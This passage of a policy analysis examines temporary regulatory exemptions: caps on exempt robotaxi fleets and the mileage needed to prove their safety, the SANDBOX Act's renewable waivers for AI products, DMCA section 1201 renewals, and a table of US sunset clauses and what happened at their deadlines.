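Article 39 of the EU's Regulation 2018/858 covers vehicles with new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer applies to a national authority and must show that the vehicle provides at least the level of safety and environmental protection that the rules require. While the European Commission decides whether to authorise approval across the EU, the authority can give provisional approval for its own country, and other member states may accept that approval.

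An American exemption on the equal-safety ground lasts at most two years, while an EU approval under Article 39 lasts at least 36 months. The Commission can attach restrictions, but once it has authorised a technology it must start adapting the ordinary rules to it. A firm in the EU therefore has more certainty than one in the United States, which must apply again to keep its exemption.

In August 2022 the European Commission adopted separate EU rules for fully automated vehicles. They cover vehicles that run in a defined area or between fixed hubs, and automated valet parking. Manufacturers have to pass audits and tests of the driving system, for which the United States has no federal standard. The rules kept these vehicles within the EU's *small series* limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year. In March 2025 the Commission promised to loosen this limit, starting with automated parking.

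The EU therefore capped vehicles that had already passed a test of their driving, while the American cap applies to vehicles for which no such test exists. That makes the American cap the more important safeguard, although it allows 1,000 more vehicles a year.

### What a capped fleet can prove

Suppose a firm uses its full American allowance, delivering 2,500 robotaxis evenly over each of two years, and each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year. In the first year it has an average of 1,250 on the road, and they drive 62.5 million miles. In the second year the average is 3,750, and they drive 187.5 million miles, bringing the two-year total to 250 million. No firm has yet come near this total, so it is best read as an upper limit.

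Kalra and Paddock, in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how many miles it takes to show that automated vehicles are safe. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the data they used. If deaths happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−λm). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than the human one, that chance has to fall to 5%:

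m = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

So the exempt fleet falls 25 million miles short even if it never kills anyone. Driving 250 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below about 1.2 per 100 million miles. The firm would have even less evidence when seeking renewal, because it has to apply 60 days before the exemption ends, when the fleet has driven about 211 million miles.

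The firm is also unlikely to complete 250 million miles without a death. The chance would be under 7% if robotaxis were as safe as human drivers, and about 26% if they were twice as safe. After one death, the firm would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

Before granting the exemption, NHTSA must find that a vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one, at a stage when the firm has little mileage data. Its finding about deaths can therefore only be a judgement based on engineering analysis and simulation. The cap on the number of vehicles limits the harm if that judgement is wrong.

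### What a higher cap changes

Carmakers have wanted a higher cap for years. The House passed a bill in September 2017 that would have raised it to 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 after that, but the Senate never voted on it. A later draft bill from Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would have allowed 90,000 vehicles a year for five years, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. The committee passed Guthrie's Motor Vehicle Modernization Act without any major provisions on automated vehicles, Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June. A separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would override state laws on automated vehicles and let manufacturers make cars without manual controls. A subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February.

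The table uses the same assumptions for each cap, including that deliveries continue at a steady rate. The last column assumes that the vehicles are twice as deadly as human drivers and that the regulator takes a year to stop them after the fleet reaches 275 million miles.

| Vehicles a year | Miles in two years | Time to 275 million miles | Vehicles on the road by then | Extra deaths in the following year |
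|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (EU small series) | 150 million | 2.7 years | 4,100 | 3 |
| 2,500 (current US cap) | 250 million | 2.1 years | 5,200 | 4 |
| 25,000 | 2.5 billion | 8 months | 16,600 | 16 |
| 90,000 | 9 billion | 4 months | 31,500 | 42 |

Raising the cap 36-fold, from 2,500 to 90,000, produces the evidence only six times sooner, and by then six times as many vehicles are on the road. A higher cap causes no extra deaths before that point, since every fleet drives the same 275 million miles. A fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would kill about six people over that distance, whatever its size. The extra deaths come afterwards, while the regulator investigates and acts, so a high cap is much safer if the regulator can stop a fleet in a week than if it needs a year.

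The case for a higher cap is strongest if the vehicles are safe. Suppose they are half as deadly as human drivers and every mile they drive replaces a human one. A cap of 2,500 instead of 90,000 would then lead to about 48 more deaths over two years. If they are twice as deadly, the lower cap would prevent about 95 deaths. A legislature confident in the vehicles could reasonably choose the higher number, and RAND researchers argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect vehicles would lead to many avoidable deaths. But that argument assumes the vehicles are already safer than human drivers, and nobody can show that for a new design without a record.

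A cap can also be too low to produce much evidence. *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by a member of the Washington, DC, council to limit each robotaxi operator to 200 vehicles in the city. Capping the whole fleet controls exposure more tightly than capping yearly sales. But 200 vehicles would drive only 10 million miles a year and would need more than 27 years to reach 275 million, so the city would have to rely on evidence from elsewhere.

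### What injuries reveal sooner

Injuries are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock used rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They also calculated how far a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers must drive to have an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence.

| Outcome | Miles needed | Time at 2,500 vehicles a year | Time at 90,000 vehicles a year |
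|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 65 million | 12 months | 2 months |
| Reported injuries | 161 million | 19 months | 3 months |
| Deaths | 11 billion | 13 years | 2.2 years |

At the current cap, a firm could have good evidence on injuries three months before it has to apply for renewal. A dangerous fleet would be detectable sooner. After about five months, with 1,000 vehicles on the road and 10 million miles driven, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about 8 injuries and one twice as dangerous would have about 15. The safer fleet would reach 15 by chance only about 1% of the time.

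Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, needs no exemption because its cars keep their steering wheels. In 2025 its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and reported 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. An exempt fleet at the cap could drive that many miles in under a year.

Injury figures can be misleading, though. People often don't report minor crashes, while robotaxi firms report nearly all of theirs, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Robotaxis also tend to drive on slower city streets, where deaths are rarer than the national average, so a fair comparison uses human drivers on the same roads. Zoox's exemption also covers some rules on protecting passengers in a crash, so its vehicles could crash less often but injure people more badly when they do. A low injury rate would then be a weaker sign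 of a low death rate than it is for an ordinary car.

Software changes complicate all these calculations, which assume that the fleet drives the same way throughout. A firm may replace its driving software many times in two years, and if a new version handles junctions differently, miles driven by the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. A faulty update can also reach every vehicle at once, in which case the cap limits how many vehicles have the fault.

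The 2017 House bill would have raised the cap on a fixed schedule, regardless of the vehicles' safety record. A drafter could instead keep the cap at 2,500 a year until a fleet had shown, over at least 161 million miles, an injury rate 20% below that of human drivers on the same roads, and then raise it to 25,000. On the assumptions above, a fleet that passed would have driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers in about five and a half years, compared with thirteen at the current cap. The test should be a number that anyone can check. A major change to the driving software should restart the count, or a firm could qualify for the higher cap with one system and use it to deploy another.

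## Setting the term and the rule for renewal

A yearly cap on sales controls exposure only if the exemption eventually ends, so a drafter who has set the cap still has to choose the length of the first term, the number of renewals and any limit on the total length. The drafter must also choose who decides on renewal, who has to prove what, and what happens if nobody decides. The renewal rule often affects how long an exemption lasts more than the first term does, although sponsors of a bill usually advertise the first term.

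### How a waiver would work under the SANDBOX Act

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced on 10 September 2025, makes most of these choices explicitly. It is still only a bill. As of May 2026, its last recorded step was referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, according to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 2750*. Opponents were still attacking it in September 2026, when the Center for American Progress published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. The same month, the Senate scheduled a procedural vote on the CLARITY Act, which contains a similar scheme for financial firms, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI*.

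The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let a firm ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive federal rules for an AI product for two years. The firm's application lists each rule, why the firm needs the waiver, the foreseeable risks, and why the benefits outweigh them. The office sends the application to the agencies that enforce those rules, and each has 90 days to approve or refuse, which can be extended once by 30 days. If an agency refuses, the firm can appeal to the office's Director, who can grant the waiver anyway. Before the waiver takes effect, the firm signs an agreement with the Director and the agency that lists the waived rules and the steps the firm will take to reduce the risks the agency identified.

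A waiver covers only the listed rules, so a rule made in 2028 would bind a firm whose waiver dates from 2027, though the firm could apply for a waiver from the new rule too. The AFL-CIO (2025), the main American union federation, therefore overstated the exemption when it told Congress that the bill would exempt companies from "any future AI regulations" for up to a decade. The bill covers almost every federal regulation and guidance document, including rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to make.

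The office could not waive statutes, state laws or consumers' rights to sue, as Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*. Cruz relies on these limits when he says, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass" and that AI firms must still follow the same laws as everyone else. He is right about statutes, but Congress often leaves the details of consumer protection to agency rules, and a firm with a waiver would not have to follow the rules it covers.

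### Choosing the first term

Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, supports sandboxes but not the one in this bill. He cites the legal scholar Hilary Allen's finding that most financial sandboxes allow between six months and two years of testing, and recommends one to two years for AI, with a few months' leeway. The bill's first term is therefore at the long end of the usual range. Critics object mainly to the four renewals, which bring the total to ten years. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of labour, consumer and environmental groups, considers this far longer than any pilot could need. Nabil adds that long waivers give a few well-connected firms a lasting advantage over competitors who must follow the rules. He puts the maximum at twelve years. One waiver can last only ten, but the bill does not stop a firm from applying for a new one for the programme's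 last two years.

The best argument for a long total term is that agencies rarely revise their rules. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. If that is typical, a firm whose waiver ends after two years will often return to a rule that no longer makes sense. The bill tries to address this by having the Director send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend, which Congress could approve by a fast procedure with limited debate. Nabil thinks this is too slow and too political to turn what regulators learn into better rules. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards worries instead that it would make temporary exemptions permanent on limited information.

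A drafter can set the first term by estimating how long it takes to gather the evidence for a renewal decision and then make the decision. A robotaxi fleet at the current American cap needs about 19 months to produce good injury data, so a one-year term would end too soon. An AI service with a million users could produce comparable data in weeks, and its developer might replace the underlying model several times in two years, so two years is a long time between decisions. The SANDBOX Act sets the same term for every product. It also has no unit cap, although it describes the waivers as being for use "on a limited basis".

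### How long a renewable exemption lasts on average

Suppose each term lasts T years, a firm can have at most n terms, and the chance of each renewal is p. This chance combines the chance that the firm asks and the chance that it gets a yes. The first term is certain, the firm reaches a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The expected duration is

T(1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹)

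Under the SANDBOX Act, T is 2 and n is 5. If p is 0.9, the sum in brackets is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.1, so the waiver lasts 8.2 years on average. If p is 0.5, it lasts 3.9 years on average. The chance of keeping the waiver for the full ten years is 66% if p is 0.9 and 6% if p is 0.5. A robot maker that sells 500 machines a month would, on average, sell about 49,000 robots without a second brake in the first case and 23,000 in the second.

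| Length of each term | Most terms allowed | Average duration if p = 0.5 | Average duration if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 2.0 years | 6.5 years |
| 2 years (SANDBOX Act) | 5 | 3.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 2 years | No limit | 4.0 years | 20 years |
| 5 years | 2 | 7.5 years | 9.5 years |

Halving the SANDBOX Act's two-year term while keeping its ten-year total would shorten the average waiver by only 1.7 years if renewal is easy. Keeping the two-year term but making renewal harder, so that the probability of renewal p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, would shorten it by 4.3 years. On average, a one-year waiver that is easy to renew outlasts a two-year waiver that is hard to renew. So for the short terms that sandboxes normally use, the renewal presumption matters more than the length of the term. Very long terms are an exception, because a five-year exemption lasts at least five years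 however strict the renewal test is.

The table also shows that a five-term limit cuts the average exemption from 20 years to 8.2 if renewal is easy. If renewal is hard, the limit makes little difference, since few firms would get that far. A legislature that can't agree on a strict renewal test should therefore set a firm limit on the number of terms.

These figures assume that p stays the same and nobody revokes a waiver early. The chance of renewal may well rise over time as customers come to depend on the product. If it were 0.5 at the first renewal, 0.7 at the second and 0.9 at the last two, the average would be 4.9 years instead of 3.9.

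### Who has to prove what at renewal

Under the SANDBOX Act, the Director "shall grant" a renewal unless relevant information or circumstances have materially changed, or the firm has broken its agreement and can't fix the breach. If there has been a material change, the firm must submit a new or amended application. A firm does not have to show that the waiver did any good, that it still needs one, or that the benefits still outweigh the risks. It must notify the Director at least 30 days before the first term ends. Its last report on the risks it has found is also due 30 days before the end, so the Director may have only a month to read it and find a reason to refuse.

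Suppose the robot maker gets a waiver of this kind from the second-brake rule at the start of 2030. In 2031 hospitals find that its robots drop patients twice as often as robots with two brakes, though the maker has kept every promise in its agreement. The Director cannot revoke the waiver, because the only ground for revocation is a breach. Even after a breach, the maker gets 30 days to correct it, and the Director can extend that period. At renewal, the Director could treat the hospital data as a material change and require a new application, which would go back to the regulator. But the Director could decide that the change isn't material and renew the waiver until the end of 2033, by which time the maker will have sold another 12,000 robots. If the maker had the burden of proof, it would have to explain the injuries before it could sell any of those robots.

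The most important phrase in the renewal clause is "materially changed," which the bill doesn't define. Two years is long enough for almost any AI product to change in some important way, so a strict Director could make nearly every firm reapply, while a lenient one could renew every waiver. Firms would then have less certainty than the words "shall grant" suggest.

The Abundance Institute, a supporter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, praises the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators". The chip designer Arm likes the waiver process because it reduces uncertainty. They have a reasonable case. A firm that has built a business around a waiver and kept its side of the agreement shouldn't lose that business because an official is overcautious or slow.

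The agreement covers only the risks the agency identified at the start, so a firm could cause a new kind of harm without breaching it. The firm must report within 72 hours any incident that harms a consumer, so the government would learn of the injuries, and injured patients could still sue. But to refuse a renewal because of those reports, the Director would still have to conclude that they meet the "materially changed" standard. Legislators could easily add a third exception for cases in which the risks now outweigh the benefits, the same comparison the bill requires for a first application.

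Consumers would also be misled, because firms would have to warn them that the product is a "temporary demonstration" that may end after the first term, even though the most likely outcome is another two years.

### Who decides

The agency that made a waived rule has no stated role in renewing the waiver. It would receive the 72-hour incident reports, but the firm's regular reports, which cover unexpected risks and the number of consumers affected, would go to the Director. The agency would get a formal say again only if the Director found a material change and the firm had to submit a new application.

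Nabil objects that the White House science office lacks the enforcement powers and specialist knowledge of a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration. Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, compares the bill with older waiver powers, such as those of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Railroad Administration. Congress gave those powers to the heads of the agencies, with some transparency and a chance for the public to comment. He fears that a White House office would hand out waivers as political favours. The Director could apply for a waiver on the office's own initiative and then decide the appeal if an agency refused. Any firm could use such a waiver once it had signed an agreement. That would at least address Nabil's complaint about advantages for selected firms, but it would expose many more people to the waiver's risks.

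The argument for an outside decider is that agencies tend to defend their own rules. An official who wrote the brake rule may be slow to admit that it is unnecessary, and will take more blame for an accident under a waiver than credit for a useful product it made possible. This is a good reason to let somebody review a refusal, but a weaker reason to leave the agency out of renewals, because by then it has two years of experience with the product. A drafter can let the agency decide and allow an appeal to an outside body, which would have to accept the agency's safety findings unless they were unreasonable.

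The bill lets a court review a decision to grant a renewal. But the court would apply the same wording as the Director, so a challenger would probably have to show that the Director had overlooked a material change or a breach.

### What happens if nobody decides

If an agency misses its deadline on a first application, the Director must presume that the agency doesn't object, and may go ahead. The agency loses its chance to refuse, but the Director still has to act, so Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* isn't quite right to describe this as an automatic grant after 90 days.

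Deadlines like this address a real problem, as GM's long wait over the Cruise Origin showed. NHTSA approved Zoox's robotaxi more quickly, but would still have missed the bill's longest deadline by about seven months. A deadline might have made the agency work faster or led to a worse decision.

An agency's silence can also make a waiver easier to renew. The written agreement must deal with the risks in the agency's record of its decision, and a silent agency leaves no record. The firm could then sign an agreement with few safety terms, which would be hard to breach and would give the Director little reason to refuse a renewal later. An agency's failure to answer in 2027 because it was too busy could still affect the waiver in 2035. A drafter who wants a deadline should at least supply a standard set of safety terms for cases in which the agency doesn't reply.

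The bill doesn't specify what happens if the Director, rather than the agency, fails to act on a renewal request. American administrative law generally keeps a licence in force while an agency considers a timely request to renew it, and defines a licence broadly enough to include an exemption, so the waiver would probably continue. The bill also doesn't specify what happens to existing waivers when the programme ends after twelve years. A firm that got its first waiver in year nine would by then have used only three of its ten possible years. One sentence could settle each question, and without it the answer may depend on a lawsuit.

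### Copyright exemptions that lapse every three years

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including the software inside phones, tractors and medical devices. The Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Each exemption ends after three years unless the Librarian grants it again, and there is no limit on renewals.

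Anyone who wants an exemption has the burden of proof. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* requires evidence that the ban on circumvention will "more likely than not" interfere with lawful uses over the next three years, so an exemption fails if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Users once had to prove the same case again in every round. Since the 2018 round, a supporter can file a short renewal petition, and the Register recommends renewal unless someone presents meaningful opposition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office received 43 renewal petitions in the current round and that on 28 October 2026 the Register announced plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, Weinberg (2026) describes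 petitioning to renew an exemption that lets people use other companies' materials in their 3D printers. Nobody objected, and two months later the Office announced that it planned to renew the exemption.

The one contested exemption lets people bypass locks to repair medical devices. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports that a federal appeals court had recently rejected a challenge to it by two industry groups. Opponents still gave the Office enough reason to treat the renewal as a new petition, with three rounds of evidence between December 2026 and March 2027. Meanwhile, the exemption remains in force until October 2027. The Office opened the process in June 2026, 16 months before the current exemptions end, which leaves time for a full review without extending the exemption or cutting it off.

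An exemption that lapses by law can therefore be almost certain to survive in practice. In the formula, p is probably above 0.9 for these exemptions, even though their supporters formally carry the burden of proof. They differ from SANDBOX Act waivers in that an outsider with evidence can force a full review, whereas only the Director could force one for a waiver.

This works in copyright partly because the companies that dislike an exemption have lawyers who follow the process. Most patients who use a lifting robot won't follow it, so a lack of objections to a renewal is weak evidence that the robot is safe. A safety exemption that copies the simplified procedure should require the firm to submit its accident data and the regulator to check it, whether or not anyone objects.

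### When a strict burden blocks safety research

Requiring applicants to justify an exemption doesn't always favour safety. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to bypass access controls on generative AI systems so that they could study biased and other harmful outputs. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) describes the concern of Jonathan Weiss, who filed the original petition, that such bias could worsen racial and gender inequalities. The NTIA, the federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the exemption. Opponents argued that the researchers hadn't met their burden of proof, including on whether the research would be lawful under copyright law.

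The Register recommended refusing the exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register agreed that the trustworthiness of AI matters but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to address it. The main obstacle was that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to close an account, which an exemption from section 1201 would not have changed. A lighter burden of proof might not have changed the result.

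But the case does show why a drafter should ask who benefits from an exemption before assigning the burden of proof. Doubt about safety is a good reason to let the robot maker's waiver end, because patients bear the risk. It is a weaker reason to refuse an exemption to a researcher who wants to test the robot's software for faults, because patients would gain from the findings. One law can contain both exemptions and set a different presumption for each.

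### A renewal clause for the lifting robot

For the maker's exemption, the clause could read:

> The exemption lasts two years. The regulator may renew it twice, for up to two years each time, if the maker shows that the exemption's benefits still outweigh its risks. The maker must apply at least nine months before the exemption ends and include all its accident data. The regulator must publish the application, invite comments and give reasons for its decision. If the maker applied on time and the regulator has not decided, the exemption continues for six months and then ends.

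Under this clause the exemption normally lasts at most six years. The six-month extension protects the maker from a slow regulator for only that long, so a safe product could still lose its exemption if the regulator never answers. A legislature that worries more about this could let the maker ask a court to order a decision. It could also let the exemption continue until the regulator decides, as the American vehicle law does, but then delay would favour the maker and the two-year term would no longer guarantee that the exemption ends.

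The application deadline also limits the evidence for renewal, because a maker that must apply nine months before the exemption expires has only 15 months of data. The regulator can reduce this problem by requiring monthly accident reports from the start and considering every report that arrives before the decision.

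## What happened when temporary exemptions reached their end dates

The renewal clause for the lifting robot allows six years at most, but legislators can amend it in year five, and a maker that has built its business on the exemption will ask them to. The table lists eight American clauses and what legislators did as each deadline approached.

| Clause | First deadline | Reason for the time limit or delay | What happened | Total time |
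|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft | December 2012, after 8 years | To let a new industry grow with fewer rules | Congress extended it at least six times, now to 1 January 2028 | 23 years |
| Ban on new taxes on internet access | October 2001, after 3 years | To protect a young industry from state and local taxes | Congress extended it eight times and made it permanent in February 2016 | 17 years as a temporary law |
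| Exception to that ban for states with older taxes | The same | To give those states time to revise their taxes | Ended on 30 June 2020 | Nearly 22 years |
| New York's permission to test driverless cars | 1 April 2018, after 1 year | To study the effects on safety and policing | Extended repeatedly, now to 1 April 2028 | 11 years |
| California's exemption for data on employees and business contacts | 1 January 2021, after 1 year | To leave time for separate rules on workers | Voters extended it once, and it ended on 1 January 2023 | 3 years |
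| Legal protection for sharing data on cyber threats | 30 September 2025, after nearly 10 years | To let Congress revisit and revise the law | Lapsed, then came back through short renewals, now to 11 December 2026 | 11 years, with gaps |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | 1 May 2025, after 1 year | None given in the bill that moved the date | Extended to 1 July 2027 | 3 years |
| Start of Colorado's AI Act | 1 February 2026 | To give legislators time to amend it | Postponed once, then replaced by a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027 | 11 months' delay |

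None of the eight exemptions ended for good on its first end date, but that doesn't establish a general renewal rate. All eight are American, concern technology or data, and were chosen because reporters, lawyers or congressional staff wrote about their deadlines. An exemption that ends quietly on schedule leaves much less of a written record, so the selection probably favours long-running ones. There is also no comparison group of exemptions without end dates, so the cases can't show whether a deadline shortened any exemption. They are more useful for seeing how renewals happen.

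### Two bars that outlasted their terms

In 2004 Congress gave the FAA authority over private human spaceflight but barred it from making most rules to protect the people on board, a bar that was to last eight years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, the bar was meant to let a new industry develop with fewer regulatory burdens. Supporters call the bar a "learning period". Meanwhile, passengers fly under an informed consent system, in which the company tells them the risks and they accept them in writing.

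In 2012, Congress extended its bar on most federal safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft to October 2015, in the same act that barred new rules on model aircraft. It later extended the bar to October 2023, and then several times for short periods, including once to 8 March 2024. SpaceNews reported that the defence act of December 2024 moved the end date from 1 January 2025 to the end of 2027.

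In September 2023 the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were "ready to develop and transition to a new safety framework", according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Congress has since extended the bar on regulation at least four times. Supporters of extension argue that regulation should follow voluntary industry standards, which companies are still writing. Congress never defined readiness in measurable terms, so both sides can claim to be right.

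The safety record is also inconclusive. As of May 2025 no passenger had died on a commercial flight, though a crew member died in a 2014 test of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. GAO, the audit office that serves Congress, reported only 38 commercial space operations with people on board from 2018 to 2023. By the method that Kalra and Paddock used for cars, 38 operations without a death show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 8% of operations would end in a death. A learning period produces safety evidence slowly when so few people fly. The FAA may not begin proposing rules until 2028, so passengers would wait years longer for a rule even if Congress let the bar expire.

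Congress also repeatedly extended the three-year ban in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, but the outcome was different. It renewed the ban through separate acts in 2001, 2004 and 2007, then five more times through provisions in spending laws in 2014 and 2015. The Congressional Research Service (2015) lists the last three renewals, which ran to 11 December 2015, then for another 11 days, then to October 2016.

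The House had passed a permanent ban on internet access taxes in June 2015, but the Senate didn't vote on its own version, partly because of a dispute over taxing online sales. According to Consumerist's *President Signs Bill Making Internet Service Tax Ban Permanent* (2016), senators instead added the text to a customs bill that was certain to pass. Congress had justified the ban as temporary help for a new technology, but made it permanent when internet access was already a mature business.

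The exception for older state taxes is a rare example of grandfathering that ended. It was meant to let states revise their tax laws, according to Mondaq's *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent*, but Congress kept it each time it renewed the ban. The permanent law then set a single final date more than four years away. Hawaii, New Mexico, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin had to stop collecting the tax on 1 July 2020 (EY, 2020). Because the ban no longer came up for renewal, these six states had no regular occasion to ask for more time, and they had little combined influence in Congress.

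### Exemptions that lapsed

California's privacy law took effect in January 2020 and gave rights to every resident whose data a large business holds. Without an exemption, that would have included the business's own staff and its contacts at other companies. Employers wanted both groups left out, but unions opposed a permanent exemption for staff. In 2019 legislators settled on a one-year exemption, to leave time for separate rules on workers' data. In 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, a ballot measure that extended the exemption to 1 January 2023.

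Legislators never passed the separate rules. In 2022 one bill would have made the exemption permanent and another would have extended it for three years, but neither passed before the session ended in August. From January 2023, employees could ask to see, correct and delete the data their employers held. Because the 2019 exemption had an end date, the unions only had to block new bills rather than pass one to end it. The ballot measure also helped them, since it lets legislators amend the law only in ways that further its privacy aims, which made another extension legally doubtful.

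The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed twice, though almost nobody wanted it to. The act protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats with each other and the government. It first expired on 30 September 2025, just as the federal government shut down. The law that reopened the government on 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It then lapsed for a few days, until a spending law of 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026 and backdated the protection to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A further stopgap extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

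Congress replaced the cyber information-sharing law's single term of nearly ten years with terms of 79, 239 and 72 days. On 8 December the House introduced another spending bill that would extend the law to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for the cyber threat-sharing law to be renewed for several years. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities want its protection to run through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) identifies the main obstacle as Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee in charge and insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. The end date has given a single senator bargaining power, which he may lose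 next year when Democrats take over the Senate.

Computer Weekly reported that the first lapse seems to have had little effect on how much data companies shared. Companies may have expected Congress to backdate the protection, or the protection may matter less than they say. A longer lapse would test this better, though few people would want one.

New York requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel. In April 2017 it relaxed that rule for one year to allow tests of automated cars. FleetOwner's *New York approves one year autonomous vehicle pilot program* lists the conditions, which included a licensed driver in the car, police supervision and $5 million of insurance. Legislators have kept extending the law since then. In 2024 the governor and the Assembly wanted two more years while the Senate wanted five, according to Bloomberg Government's *Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Extensions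 Advance with NY Budget Plans* (2024), and legislators adopted the two-year extension.

In 2026 the extension was part of the state budget, which legislators passed about two months late. Waymo's permits to test eight cars in Manhattan and Brooklyn expired on 31 March, so it had to stop testing, though people could still drive the cars manually to collect data. The budget bill (New York State Legislature, 2026) moves the testing law's end date to 1 April 2028. It backdates two other expired provisions to 1 April 2026 but not the testing law, so it is doubtful whether anyone could lawfully have run tests in the gap.

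The lapse at least put the burden on Waymo. THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026) reports that it had spent more than $3 million lobbying city and state leaders without getting the permanent law it wanted. In February the governor withdrew a plan for commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature.

 

Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal* (2026) attributes that explanation to the governor's spokesperson. Neither side has won a permanent law, so the pilot continues, but it has produced little evidence to inform a decision. Waymo reported no collisions in the city, but a few months of driving by eight cars with a specialist behind the wheel is too little to establish much, and the company declined to share its findings with THE CITY.

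### Two state AI laws

Utah's AI Policy Act took effect in May 2024 with a repeal date one year later. It created a state office that can grant companies relief from state rules while they test AI products. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) only moved the repeal date to 1 July 2027. A companion bill narrowed the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. Legislators amended the act again in 2026. Supporters of sunsets hope for roughly this pattern of a short first term with changes at its end, although legislators could have made the same changes without a deadline.

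The current text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) limits each company's relief to 12 months, with at most two 12-month extensions. The office may refuse an extension, whereas the SANDBOX Act's Director must normally grant one. But the act has no provision for agreements that outlast the office. A company that signs a 12-month agreement in March 2027 would have eight months left at the repeal date, and the office that is supposed to audit it would no longer exist.

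Postponing the start date of Colorado's 2024 AI Act worked like a temporary exemption for everyone, as did the EU's delay of its high-risk rules. The act was due to begin on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis, worried about its cost to businesses and local governments, called a special session in August 2025, where legislators couldn't agree on amendments and instead postponed the act to 30 June 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

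The second deadline did lead to a decision. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act on 27 April 2026. Four days later senators introduced a replacement, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The old act would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. The new one mainly requires them to tell people about automated decisions, explain bad outcomes and offer human review. Until 2030, it also gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before the attorney general can sue. Colorado never applied the original act to anyone, so legislators rewrote it with no evidence of how it worked in practice.

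Businesses are now asking for more time again. The attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement, and asks that duties begin at least twelve months after the final rules. The complaint that the promise is vague is fair, and consumers could make it too, because an informal promise of leniency has no end date.

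### Whether end dates produce real review

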